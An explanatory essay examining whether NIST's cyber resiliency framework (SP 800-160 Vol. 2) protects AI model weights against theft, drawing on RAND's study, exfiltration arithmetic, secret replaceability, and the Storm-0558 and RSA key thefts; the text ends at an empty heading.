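# Cyber resiliency goals and the irreversible loss of confidentiality: protecting model weights that cannot be un-stolen

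## What cyber resiliency engineering is and what model weights are

Cyber resiliency engineering is the practice of designing computer systems so that an organization can keep doing its essential work during an attack and recover afterwards. But recovery cannot reverse the theft of an AI model. A company can rebuild every server and resume service to every customer, and the intruder will still have a copy that works as well as the original.

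The main reference for cyber resiliency engineering is *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that writes security standards and guidelines for federal information systems. It defines cyber resiliency as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adversity affecting systems that depend on computers and networks. Engineers usually cite it as Special Publication (SP) 800-160, Volume 2, Revision 1.

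### Basic security terms

Security engineers work with three properties of information, known by their initials as the CIA triad. Confidentiality means that information does not reach people who are not authorized to see it; NIST's glossary describes it as "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure". Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed the information, and availability means that people entitled to use it can get it when they need it. *CIA Triad* (2024), an entry in the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) glossary, uses NIST's wording for all three.

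An attack can damage one of these properties and leave the others intact. A criminal gang that encrypts a company's disks and demands a ransom takes away availability, which a good backup restores. An intruder who copies a file takes away only confidentiality, because the original is unaltered and programs can still use it.

Such copying is called exfiltration, which OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) defines, again following NIST, as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". The word "transfer" can mislead, because the original files stay where they were. The owner can therefore detect the copying only from any traces it left in logs and network records.

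Ross and colleagues focus mainly on the advanced persistent threat, or APT, an adversary with expert skills and large resources that pursues its target repeatedly over a long period and adapts to the defense. An APT may combine computer intrusion with physical access and deception, or tamper with equipment and software before the victim buys them. By definition, it aims to exfiltrate information, to undermine a mission or an organization, or to position itself to do either later. Many writers reserve the term for states, but Ross and colleagues include criminal groups with the same characteristics. They exclude insiders, though they concede that an APT actor using an employee's stolen access may look exactly like an insider. The exclusion matters for an AI company because an employee who copies the model does the same harm as a foreign intelligence service that copies it.

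### Model weights

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, turns an input into an output through many steps of arithmetic on a very large set of stored numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs are good, and the resulting numbers are the model's weights. The US research organization RAND (2024), which studied how to protect the weights of the most capable models, uses "weights" to mean all the parameters a model learns in training, including the additive terms called biases.

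Weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate that GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years of computing (GPUs are the chips that do most of this work). A thief who has the weights avoids that expense, along with collecting the training data and doing the research that made the training efficient. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power for inference, which means running the finished model, and the architecture, which is the layout of the network that shows where each number goes. RAND put the cost of inference in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Many engineers have to know the architecture, and it is small enough for one of them to memorize and take out. A thief might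 also be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can therefore run the model, and can do so without supervision. A developer who offers a model as an online service can watch how customers use it, refuse requests and close accounts, but these controls work only on the developer's own machines. On the thief's machines, RAND expects abuse "without restrictions or monitoring" to be entirely feasible. The owner also has no way to recall the copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and it cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. None of this applies to a model whose developer has chosen to publish the weights, because guarding a particular copy then achieves nothing.

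The size of the weights is the one physical fact that favors the defender, because large files take longer to transfer. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte if each parameter is stored in 8 bits, or 2 terabytes at 16 bits. Sending 1 terabyte takes a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second and about nine days at 10 megabits per second. By comparison, a 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes long and fits easily into a single network packet.

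A thief who works over a network must therefore keep a large flow of data going for hours or days without anyone noticing or cutting it off. RAND's working assumption is that frontier models reach terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent than the theft of a small secret. But size does little against someone who can walk up to the machine, because a terabyte fits on a portable drive. A commercial developer also cannot simply disconnect the machines that hold the weights, because access to a model is usually sold through an online service that must be available at nearly all times.

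### The origin and standing of SP 800-160 Volume 2

Deborah Bodeau and Richard Graubart wrote the Cyber Resiliency Engineering Framework in 2011 for MITRE, a nonprofit company that does research for the US government. They later wrote the NIST document with Rosalie McQuaid, also of MITRE, and Ron Ross and Victoria Pillitteri of NIST. Ross and colleagues describe their framework as based on MITRE's and consistent with it.

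*Cyber Resiliency Engineering Aid* (Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues, 2015), an intermediate version of the framework, sets out four goals and eight objectives that reappear in the NIST volume with almost the same wording. The most visible change is that NIST renamed MITRE's fourth goal from "Evolve" to "Adapt". The goals took their present form years before GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra existed, and were written for weapons, government networks and business systems in general.

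NIST announced a final public draft of the first edition in September 2019 on its project page, *Systems Security Engineering (SSE) Project* (2016). Ross and colleagues released a draft of Revision 1 in August 2021, took comments until 20 September, and published the final text on 9 December. NIST called it a major update in its release notice, *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021). The revision aligned the supporting safeguards with the current edition of NIST's general catalogue, adopted a single scheme for classifying threats, and added an appendix on industrial control systems.

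The document is guidance that organizations outside government may use voluntarily. Ross and colleagues say that it is not a recipe, and they expect each organization to select some or all of the goals, objectives and techniques and adapt them to its own systems and threats. Two organizations can therefore both apply the framework correctly and have few measures in common.

NIST has not replaced Revision 1. Its list of publications for the project, updated in April 2025, gives the 2021 text as the final version of Volume 2, and the agency has since built on that text twice. In August 2025 it added a safeguard, SA-24, "Design for Cyber Resiliency", to its general catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53. NIST summarized SA-24 as a recommendation to design systems that survive an attack "while maintaining critical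 functions". The full text, which the reference site CSF Tools reproduces in *SA-24*, refers readers to Volume 2 for details and repeats the four goals almost word for word. It consists largely of blanks that the organization fills in with the goals, objectives, techniques and design principles it has chosen and then implements.

SA-24 is also optional. NIST maintains baselines, which are starting sets of safeguards for systems of low, moderate and high impact. SA-24 is in none of them, and NIST did not change the baselines when it issued the new safeguard.

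The second addition came in May 2026, when NIST revised its enhanced requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information (sensitive government information that is not classified) on systems outside the federal government. The revision includes new mappings to the protection strategies in SP 800-160, so NIST now draws on the resiliency framework to protect information.

### The assumption that the attacker gets in and stays

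Cyber resiliency differs from older security disciplines mainly in what it assumes. Continuity planning, as Bodeau and colleagues describe it, assumes an event that everyone can recognize, such as a flood or a power cut. Conventional security tries to keep confidentiality, integrity and availability at an acceptable level through perimeter defenses and internal controls. Bodeau and colleagues build cyber resiliency on both, but assume that they have failed against a stealthy and sophisticated adversary, who may already have a foothold.

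Ross and colleagues make the same assumption, in two parts. The first is that a sophisticated adversary will get in, because modern systems are so large and complex that such an attacker can always find a weakness, such as an unpatched flaw, a badly configured machine, a deceived employee or a compromised supplier. The second is that the adversary will stay. Defenders can seldom be certain that they have removed an intruder completely, and an intruder they have removed may come back. The time between entry and detection, called dwell time, can be months or years, and in the worst case the intruder is never detected. Ross and colleagues give examples of footholds that are especially hard to find, such as a hidden implant in the firmware of a network switch or a compiler altered to insert malicious code into programs whose source code looks clean.

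Many of the framework's techniques are designed to work without detecting an intruder, so that the defense does not fail whenever detection does. Ross and colleagues write that some effects, including exfiltration, may be discovered only after long observation or forensic analysis. They add that in some situations the best available outcome is to contain or slow the intruder for long enough for the defender to complete the primary mission.

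The premise is realistic for model weights. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. But a long dwell time means something different when the target is a file, because an intruder who stays for months while the service keeps running has time to send out a terabyte many times over, even on a slow connection.

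### The four goals and the eight objectives

The top level of the framework has four goals, one for each verb in the definition of cyber resiliency. "Adversity" in the table covers natural disasters, equipment failures and heavy loads as well as attacks, and expressly includes an APT that has already established itself in the system.

| Goal | NIST's definition |
|---|---|
| Anticipate | "Maintain a state of informed preparedness for adversity." |
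| Withstand | "Continue essential mission or business functions despite adversity." |
| Recover | "Restore mission or business functions during and after adversity." |
| Adapt | "Modify mission or business functions and/or supporting capabilities" to suit the changes that the organization foresees in technology, operations or threats. |

A mission or business function is whatever the organization exists to do. For an AI company, the essential ones would presumably include training models and answering customers' requests. Three of the four definitions concern functions of that kind. Ross and colleagues comment briefly on each goal. Anticipating involves contingency plans and intelligence about likely attackers. An organization can withstand an attack without knowing that one is under way, or while blaming the symptoms on user error. The hard part of recovery is judging how far to trust what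 has been restored, since an attacker may use the confusion to get in again. Adapting can mean changing procedures as well as technology, and they list artificial intelligence among the developments that may require it.

Below the goals are eight objectives, which are more specific and easier to relate to particular threats:

- Prevent or Avoid: Stop an attack from succeeding, or keep adverse conditions from arising at all.
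- Prepare: "Maintain a set of realistic courses of action that address predicted or anticipated adversity."
- Continue: "Maximize the duration and viability of essential mission or business functions during adversity."
- Constrain: "Limit damage from adversity."
- Reconstitute: "Restore as much mission or business functionality as possible after adversity."
- Understand: Maintain a useful picture of what the mission and business depend on, and of the state of those resources.
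- Transform: "Modify mission or business functions and supporting processes" to cope better with adversity and with a changing environment.
- Re-Architect: "Modify architectures to handle adversity and address environmental changes more effectively."

For Ross and colleagues, the goals link cyber resiliency to other kinds of resilience, such as that of a power grid or a town, and let managers state broad priorities. Engineering analysis begins with the objectives. Each organization restates them in terms of its own system, decides which matter most to it, and then asks how fully, how quickly and with what confidence it can achieve each one. An AI company could, for instance, restate "Limit damage from adversity" as a limit on how much of a model an intruder can copy before someone intervenes, though Ross and colleagues don't give this example themselves.

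Engineers achieve the objectives through fourteen techniques, each a broad class of technologies and practices. Every technique includes narrower implementation approaches, and engineers use a separate set of design principles to choose among them.

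## Check what the four goals were written to protect

None of the four goals mentions information. The definitions of Withstand, Recover and Adapt all refer to "mission or business functions", and copying a file doesn't interrupt any of them. On a literal reading, a company that keeps its model service running while someone steals the weights has met the goal of withstanding the attack. NIST may have meant something broader, since the 310-page document deals with confidentiality in several other places.

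### The goals one by one

Ross and colleagues list strategies for each goal, and these are a better guide than the one-line definitions to what an organization would do.

Anticipate is the only goal whose definition does not mention functions. Its strategies include deterrence, avoidance, prevention, planning, preparation and "morphing", which means continually changing the system so that its exposed points do not stay the same. All of these take effect before an attacker has finished, so they can all help keep weights secret.

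The strategies for Withstand are absorption, deflection and discarding. Absorption means accepting some damage to part of the system, limiting the effect on the rest and repairing the damage automatically. This works for servers, since a company can lose one in a thousand and hardly notice, but not for copies of the weights, since a thief needs only one to have the whole model. Deflection is more useful because a decoy may draw an intruder away from the real weights. Discarding means removing parts that show signs of damage and carrying on without them. It protects the weights if the defender removes the right machine before the copying is complete.

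The strategies for Recover are to revert to an earlier state that the defender trusts, reconstitute the important functions, and replace damaged or suspect parts. An organization can apply these only to its own systems. They may drive the intruder out, which protects models the organization trains later, but they have no effect on a copy of the weights that has already been stolen.

The strategies for Adapt are correcting known weaknesses, hardening the system and reorienting defenses toward expected threats. Hardening a server that holds weights helps keep them secret, and the definition of Adapt can include this because it mentions "supporting capabilities" alongside functions. The gap is therefore narrower for Adapt than the wording suggests. The main difficulty is with Recover and the part of Withstand that consists of tolerating losses.

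The goals are worded this way because Ross and colleagues took them from what many older definitions of resilience have in common. They quote ten such definitions, for subjects that include nations, communities and networks, and write that all share a concern with disruption, adversity, errors, faults and failures. They also kept the goals, objectives and techniques general enough to apply to a water-powered sawmill. Secrecy has no natural place in a vocabulary that must cover a flood stopping a sawmill, because a flood cannot copy anything.

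### Where the mission comes before the information

The goals imply this priority, and Ross and colleagues also state it explicitly. They write in their introduction that "all discussions of cyber resiliency focus on assuring mission or business functions". In an appendix on what distinguishes the discipline, they add that this focus is "in contrast to focusing on the protection of information".

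The same appendix allows a defender to sacrifice parts of the system that matter less to the mission in order to contain an attack. Ranking parts this way can be badly wrong when the goal is to protect weights. A test server with a spare copy of the weights may contribute nothing to the service that customers pay for, yet theft of that copy does as much harm as theft from the main cluster. The defender can disconnect such a server with little effect on the service, but abandoning it to the intruder would give away the weights.

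Ross and colleagues make a similar distinction between cyber resiliency and zero trust, an approach to security in which users and programs aren't trusted just because they are inside the organization's network. Both approaches assume that threats exist inside the network as well as outside. But cyber resiliency aims to complete a mission under attack, while zero trust is "focused on preventing unauthorized access to data and services". A zero trust architecture should also always provide comprehensive monitoring, fine-grained risk-based access controls, and automation, whereas each organization chooses its own techniques for cyber resiliency.

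Cyber resiliency and zero trust differ more in purpose than in tools. Some resiliency techniques are essential to zero trust, including Segmentation, which separates parts of a system from one another, and Privilege Restriction, which limits what each user and program may do. An engineer protecting weights might therefore buy the same equipment for either purpose, but the acceptance test would differ. The engineer would have to show that unauthorized people cannot reach the data if the project is zero trust, and that the work continues if it is resiliency.

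The passage on trade-offs is the most awkward one for anyone guarding a secret. Ross and colleagues write that a system may need to operate "transiently in an unsafe (or insecure) state" to meet the objectives Continue or Reconstitute. They permit this rather than recommend it, since it depends on how stakeholders rank the system's required properties. Elsewhere they say that a system should be "securely resilient", meaning that it stays in a secure state despite disruption, including while it moves between normal and degraded operation. These statements conflict, and the organization has to choose between them.

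For many systems, it is reasonable to accept a short lapse in security to restore service. With model weights, an attacker may be able to steal everything during that lapse. Sending 1 terabyte at 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes, so if an operator switches off outbound filtering for half an hour to get customers back online, an attacker has time to send out two complete copies.

Ross and colleagues follow the same priority in the appendix that identifies which safeguards in SP 800-53 support resiliency. If a safeguard mainly serves confidentiality, integrity or availability against threats other than an APT, they class it as conventional security. They generally leave out safeguards that keep an adversary from getting in, such as managing user identifiers and controlling physical access, and they leave out personnel security altogether. These exclusions matter for a file that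 fits on a portable drive, because a list of resiliency measures would not normally include checks on who may enter the machine room or whom the company hires.

### Where the framework covers theft

The evidence on the other side is substantial. NIST's definition of an APT lists exfiltration first among the attacker's aims, and Ross and colleagues include "exfiltrated or exposed information" among the harms in their model of an attack's consequences. Their model also covers harm to people outside the organization, such as those whose personal data an attacker has taken. That scope fits model weights, because misuse of a stolen model may harm people with no connection to the company that trained it.

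They also recognize that theft can leave systems running. Older forms of resilience engineering, they explain, assume that someone can detect the harmful event or its immediate consequences. An APT may instead work unseen for a long time, and the harm it does, including the exfiltration of sensitive information, "may be non-disruptive". They add that the disruption may come later, when the defender discovers what happened and removes compromised or suspect components. Theft of weights could follow this course, with customers losing service only when the company starts to respond.

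Two of the eight objectives can cover secrecy as written. Prevent or Avoid applies because stealing a file is an attack, and one of its sample metrics is the share of sensitive data that the organization has encrypted. However, Ross and colleagues warn that prevention is feasible only "under restricted circumstances". The other is Constrain, or limiting damage, which they apply specifically to critical or high-value assets, including those that contain or process sensitive information. A footnote defines damage broadly enough to include a reduced ability to achieve confidentiality. Given both passages, an organization can apply Constrain to a secret.

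These objectives also connect secrecy to the goals. Ross and colleagues map Prevent or Avoid to Anticipate and Withstand, and Constrain to Withstand and Recover. Both objectives therefore support Withstand, even though that goal's definition mentions only functions. For a secret, Constrain can support Recover only by stopping further losses while repairs go on.

Despite the screening questions, several of the safeguards that they selected have little to do with keeping a service running:

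| Safeguard in SP 800-53 | What it does | Resiliency techniques it supports |
|---|---|---|
| SC-7(10) | Prevents exfiltration across the system's boundary | Analytic Monitoring, Non-Persistence, Coordinated Protection |
| SI-4(18) | Analyzes network traffic for covert exfiltration | Analytic Monitoring |
| AU-13(3) | Looks for unauthorized replication of information | Analytic Monitoring |
| AC-3(11) | Restricts access to specific types of information | Privilege Restriction |
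| SC-28(1) | Encrypts stored information | Deception, Substantiated Integrity |
| SI-20 | Taints data with hidden features that help to trace a stolen copy | Deception |

Non-Persistence means keeping data, services or connections only for as long as necessary. Coordinated Protection includes testing one's own defenses by attacking them, and Substantiated Integrity means checking for corruption. Encryption comes under Deception because that technique includes hiding critical assets from the adversary. None of the fourteen techniques is called "confidentiality", but they include some of the means of protecting it.

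SC-7(10) is the closest match to the problem of protecting weights. It requires an organization to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests as often as the organization decides, according to myctrl.tools' copy of the text, *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*. The suggested methods include disconnecting external network interfaces except when explicitly needed, and comparing traffic with the expected volume and type. Comparing traffic is promising for weights because a terabyte file is hard to hide in the traffic of a service that mostly sends out text.

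Most safeguards in the table restrict access to information, or block or detect its copying. Encryption works differently, because a thief who copies an encrypted file without its key cannot use it. Tainting can help identify a thief but does not stop them from using what they took.

### SP 800-172: resiliency in the service of secrecy

NIST SP 800-172, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), is evidence that resiliency covers more than continuity. Its requirements are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of sensitive government information on contractors' systems. They apply to information that attracts APTs because it belongs to a critical program or a high-value asset. Pillitteri and Ross also worked on SP 800-160 Volume 2. The current text, Revision 3, replaced the February 2021 edition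 in May 2026.

The earlier edition is better evidence because its objective was confidentiality. Ross and Pillitteri (2025) gave "the expansion of security objectives to include integrity and availability" as one reason for adding requirements in the public draft of Revision 3, which has the same title. So NIST was applying ideas from cyber resiliency to protecting secrets in 2021, the year it published the current resiliency framework.

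*Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists three components of the strategy behind the requirements: penetration-resistant architecture, damage-limiting operations and cyber resiliency. The first makes it harder for an adversary to get in and stay in, and the second detects a successful intrusion and limits its effects. The three components are meant to reinforce one another. NIST sorts the requirements into 17 families and maps each one to the strategy.

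Requirement 3.13.3e in the 2021 edition, to confuse and mislead adversaries, shows what a resiliency technique can do for a secret. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.13.3e*, a commercial paraphrase, describes three ways of doing so. Misdirection sends an intruder into a decoy environment. Tainting plants data whose later appearance proves exfiltration. Disinformation spreads false claims about the system, and may make an adversary place less value on what it has stolen.

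The last idea is one of the few that aim to reduce the harm after a theft, but it probably works badly for weights. A thief can run a stolen model and look at its answers, whereas a spy who has stolen a plan or a design may have no quick way to tell whether it is genuine. Decoys and tainted copies are more promising, though a decoy has to give convincing answers if the thief runs it before leaving.

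SP 800-172 also has a limited reach. Pillitteri and Ross say that its requirements apply only when a federal agency selects them and writes them into a contract or other agreement, and they don't expect any agency to select them all. The Department of War, for example, drew on an earlier version for the top level of its certification scheme for contractors. A company's own commercial weights are not controlled unclassified information merely because they are valuable. They qualify only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires someone to safeguard them, so in most cases an AI developer would adopt SP 800-172 by choice.

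The document does establish that resiliency techniques can serve confidentiality when they are applied for that purpose. Before discussing techniques, Pillitteri and Ross name the information they want to protect and state the properties it must keep. They also present the requirements as a supplement to SP 800-171, which contains the basic requirements for the same kind of information. A developer who starts from the four goals of SP 800-160 has to supply both the definition of what to protect and the basic requirements.

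### The reply that security comes first

Defenders of the framework can answer that it was never meant to protect secrets by itself. Ross and colleagues write that its concepts and practices "assume a foundation of security", and that some of its techniques depend on ordinary security controls working correctly. They say the four goals "complement" confidentiality, integrity and availability. The goals apply to missions and business functions, the three security properties apply to information, and an organization needs both.

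Ross made the same point when the revision came out in draft. Nextgov's *NIST Updates Cyber Resiliency Guide to Account for Increasingly Sophisticated Threats* (2021) quotes him as saying that defenders would still try to stop attackers but would also add measures to limit the damage once attackers were inside. He compared this to a house where burglars who get through the front door find a vault or a safe in every room.

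Model weights fall under Volume 1 of SP 800-160, which deals with security in general and defines it as freedom from conditions that can cause "loss of assets with unacceptable consequences". Assets in this sense include data, software and intellectual property. Volume 2 is meant to be used with Volume 1, so a developer should identify the weights as an asset under Volume 1 and use Volume 2 to keep the business going under attack.

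This is a convincing answer to the charge that NIST forgot about secrecy, but a less convincing plan for protecting weights, because the framework also assumes that ordinary security will fail against a sophisticated adversary. When that happens to a business function, resiliency keeps the system running in a degraded state while the defender repairs it. But if ordinary security was the only thing protecting the weights, an intruder who gets past it can steal them, and repairing the system won't undo the theft.

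Ross's house suggests a way around this difficulty, because an intruder who gets through the front door still has to leave with the contents of the safe. The framework assumes that the adversary will get in and stay, but not that it will take everything it came for. Until the weights have been fully copied out, a defender can still restrict who may read them, keep them encrypted, watch the outbound traffic and cut a connection. For a terabyte, the time between entry and a complete copy may be hours or days. The resiliency techniques that help secrecy are mostly useful during this time, as a second line of defense after other measures have failed to keep the intruder out.

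Yet Ross went on, in the remarks Nextgov quotes, to describe resiliency as a system's ability to absorb an attack and continue operating "even if it's not in a perfect state". This is a different idea from the safe. A service can still be useful at half speed, but once someone outside has a complete, readable copy of the weights, no partial secrecy remains.

### What remains of the mismatch

A defender might try to close the gap by treating secrecy as something the organization must maintain. The text partly supports this. Ross and colleagues allow an organization to define the consequences of an attack by their effect on "preserving required properties" as well as on the performance of functions, and they expect it to restate the objectives in its own terms. An AI company could therefore name the secrecy of its weights as a required property and interpret the goals accordingly.

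Three of the goals still make sense after the substitution. Anticipate means preparing for attempts at theft, Withstand means keeping every readable copy inside while an intruder is present, and Adapt means changing the system as methods of theft change. Withstand also becomes much more demanding, because a company that loses the weights now fails it even if there was no downtime. No one can achieve the fourth goal, Recover, which becomes "restore the secrecy of the weights during and after adversity."

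Most of the mismatch therefore comes from using the framework alone, or from adopting its goals without specifying what they are meant to protect. The framework explicitly builds on conventional security and counts disclosure as damage, and SP 800-172 is a working example of using the two together. A company misapplies the framework if it claims to protect its weights because it has met the four goals as written.

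Part of the problem is in the framework itself. It treats exfiltration as a harm, but its definition of Recover doesn't mention that recovery may do nothing about that harm. The material that would correct a literal reading is mostly in footnotes and appendices. SA-24, the optional safeguard that repeats the four goals, omits this material, which is in Volume 2. An organization that fills in SA-24's blanks with backup and continuity measures could satisfy its wording without doing anything to protect secrecy.

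The framework also has no rule for cases in which keeping the service running puts the secret at risk. Ross and colleagues leave the ranking to the organization. A neutral document for weapons, factories and office networks could hardly do otherwise, since shutting down a power grid to protect a file would usually make no sense. But Ross and colleagues suggest that an organization's risk management strategy can set an order of precedence for its responses, such as "harden, sensor, isolate, obfuscate". An AI developer could likewise use its strategy to state, before any attack, that keeping the weights secret ranks above keeping the service running.

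## Decide whether the secret can be replaced once it leaks

Ranking secrecy above service makes sense for model weights, but it would be excessive for many of an AI company's other secrets. If an employee's password leaks, for example, the company can issue a new one within minutes. The right preparation for a theft depends largely on whether the owner can replace the stolen secret.

### Why repair does not restore secrecy

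Availability and integrity are properties of the defender's own systems. An outage ends when engineers bring the service back. An altered database does harm for as long as people rely on it, and restoring a clean version stops the harm.

Confidentiality also depends on what people outside the organization know or possess, and the defender can't change that by repairing its own machines. Deleting the original doesn't help either, because the thief still has a copy.

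### The arithmetic of outages and thefts

Engineers calculate availability as the average time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the average repair time. A service with one 3-day outage a year has an availability of 365 / (365 + 3), or 99.2%. If the company cuts the repair time to 3 hours, availability rises to 8,760 / (8,760 + 3), or 99.97%, although attackers succeed just as often. A company that cannot stop attacks can therefore reach almost any level of availability by repairing faster.

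The calculation for a secret does not include repair time. If successful thefts occur at a constant rate of λ per year, the probability that none has happened after t years is e^(−λt). If λ is 0.1, the probability that the secret survives is about 82% after two years, 61% after five years and 37% after ten. The table shows how the same two improvements change each measure.

| | At the start | Repair 24 times faster | Half as many successful attacks |
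|---|---|---|---|
| Availability, with one 3-day outage a year | 99.2% | 99.97% | 99.6% |
| Chance that a secret survives two years, at a 10% yearly rate of theft | 82% | 82% | 90% |

The defender would have to cut the rate to about 0.5% a year, a twentieth of the original figure, to have a 99% chance of keeping the secret for two years.

The two calculations are versions of the same model. If a system fails at rate λ and the defender repairs it at rate μ, it works for a share μ / (λ + μ) of the time in the long run. A theft can't be repaired, so μ is zero and so is the long-run share. At any constant rate of theft above zero, someone will eventually steal the secret, and the defender can only hope it no longer matters by then.

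The 10% figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured the true rate for model weights. The rate probably changes over time, because attackers improve and a model attracts them most while it is among the best available. If it does, the exponent becomes the rate added up over the whole period, and it still doesn't include repair time.

In this calculation, a "theft" means a completed copy, so a defender can lower λ by responding fast enough to stop a transfer before it finishes.

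### Three classes of secret

A defender cannot reduce what a thief knows, but can sometimes make the knowledge useless. In *Stealing Fingerprints*, the security writer Bruce Schneier said that people know how to deal with stolen credentials, such as passwords and credit card numbers. They detect the theft as quickly as possible and change the credential. He saw no real way to recover from the theft of personal information, such as medical records. He treated biometrics (measurements of the body, such as fingerprints) separately because people increasingly use them like passwords but cannot change them.

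Personal information and biometrics can be treated as one class for planning purposes, because the owner can replace neither. Cryptography adds a class that Schneier did not need, consisting of secrets that the owner routinely replaces before a thief can collect enough of them.

| Class | Examples | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Revocable | Passwords, card numbers, signing keys | Make the systems that accept the secret refuse it, and issue a new one |
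| Renewable | Session keys, which encrypt a single connection; shares of a split secret | Replace the secret on a schedule, before enough has leaked to be useful |
| Irreplaceable | Fingerprints, messages already sent, model weights | Nothing that restores secrecy |

A secret can be replaced after a leak if its owner controls what makes it useful. A password is useful only while a server accepts it, so an owner who controls the server can make it reject a stolen password. Model weights run on any suitable computer, so a thief can use them without anyone's approval. The company can train its own copy further, but the stolen copy will still work as well as it did on the day of the theft.

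Whether replacing a stolen encryption key helps depends on what else the thief has. Suppose a company keeps its weights encrypted and an intruder steals only the key. The company can make that key useless by encrypting the weights again with a new key and destroying every copy encrypted with the old one. But if the intruder has already copied the encrypted file, the stolen key will open that copy whatever the company does. An incident plan to rotate all keys is therefore incomplete unless someone also finds out which encrypted files the intruder took.

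### What encrypted messaging can repair

Cryptographers have worked out how a conversation can become private again after someone steals its keys. Forward secrecy means a thief who steals today's keys cannot use them to decrypt earlier messages. Post-compromise security means later messages become secret again, even if the thief took every key on the device. The protocol behind the messaging app Signal has both properties.

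Forward secrecy comes from deleting keys. In a simple design, two phones share a key k₁ and use it for one message. Each phone then calculates the next key as k₂ = H(k₁) and deletes k₁. H is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. A thief who copies k₃ cannot work back to k₂ or k₁, so the first two messages stay unreadable even if the thief recorded them in encrypted form. But H is public, so with this design alone, the thief can also calculate every later key and read any later message they intercept.

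To get post-compromise security, the phones have to add something the thief does not know. From time to time, each phone chooses a new random number and sends the other a value derived from it, usually in a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. The phones mix this secret into the next key, so a thief who has only the old keys can no longer calculate the new one. This fails if the thief still has access to one of the phones and can read the new numbers, or uses the stolen keys to impersonate one side during the exchange.

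Suppose that a thief records all the encrypted traffic, copies the keys from a phone on Wednesday morning and then loses access to the phone. On Friday morning the phones complete a new key exchange. Forward secrecy protects the messages from Monday and Tuesday, provided that the phones had deleted both the keys and the messages themselves before the theft. The thief will always be able to read everything sent between Wednesday morning and Friday morning, because the new exchange restores secrecy only for messages sent after it.

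A model's weights are like a single long message. Once a thief has read it, the company's later precautions can protect only the models it has yet to train, and only after it removes the intruder, as with the phones. The company can also get the equivalent of forward secrecy by destroying models it no longer needs, so that a later intruder can't steal them, but it must destroy every copy.

### Stolen keys at Microsoft and RSA

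In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a signing key it had stolen from Microsoft to break into the email of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, reports an assessment that the group is affiliated with the Chinese government.

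Microsoft's mail servers let in users who presented a token, a digitally signed piece of data that identifies the user. Anyone with the signing key could therefore make tokens for other people's accounts. Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 for consumer accounts only, but because of a flaw in how its mail service checked tokens, the key also worked for business and government accounts. The group could have entered essentially any mailbox on the service.

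The US State Department noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. In the Board's timeline, Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. But elsewhere in the report, Microsoft discovered only on 26 June that the group was signing its own tokens, and by 27 June had cleared stored data from its systems to invalidate every credential derived from the key. Whichever date is right, the revocation worked. Almost immediately, Microsoft saw the group try phishing, or deceptive messages, to get back into the mailboxes it had lost.

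Revoking the key also helped the investigators. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with the key, so any new signature had to come from the intruders. The intruders kept trying to use it, and these attempts helped Microsoft establish how far their access had reached.

Revoking the key could not recover the email that the group had already taken. The group had been in some mailboxes for at least six weeks and had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Some of the mailboxes belonged to staff preparing the Secretary of State's visit to Beijing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tried to stop the intrusion until Microsoft revoked the key, and then worked to find out what the group had copied.

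Microsoft could have made the stolen key useless two years earlier. It had intended to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed this because it had trouble strengthening the consumer system. It replaced consumer keys by hand and infrequently, and stopped entirely in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. The responsible teams had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. In effect, Microsoft avoided further outages by accepting a risk to its customers' secrets.

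If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, Storm-0558 could not have used it in 2023, though the group might have stolen a newer one. Scheduled replacement works even when nobody has noticed a theft. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, despite assigning teams to investigate 46 hypotheses. The Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. An owner who revokes secrets only after discovering a theft will miss any others it doesn't know were stolen.

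Security industry researchers also link Storm-0558 to the 2011 theft of authentication secrets from the security company RSA. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the thieves took secret keys used by SecurID tokens, which tens of millions of people had at the time. A SecurID token is a small device that displays a new code every minute or so, calculated from the time and a key stored inside it. The user types the code when logging in, normally together with a PIN. Someone who has the key can calculate the same codes without the device, which leaves the PIN as the only barrier.

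These keys were revocable in principle, because each customer could set its login server to reject the old tokens. But each key was sealed inside a physical device, so replacing it meant making a new device, delivering it and registering it to its user. RSA later replaced tokens for many of its customers. Until the new devices arrived, a customer had to either keep accepting codes that the thieves might be able to calculate or lock out its own staff. Microsoft needed days to invalidate a single key on its own servers. An organization should therefore know in advance how long a replacement would take and who would do it, because a thief can use the secret until it is revoked.

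### Fingerprints at the Office of Personnel Management

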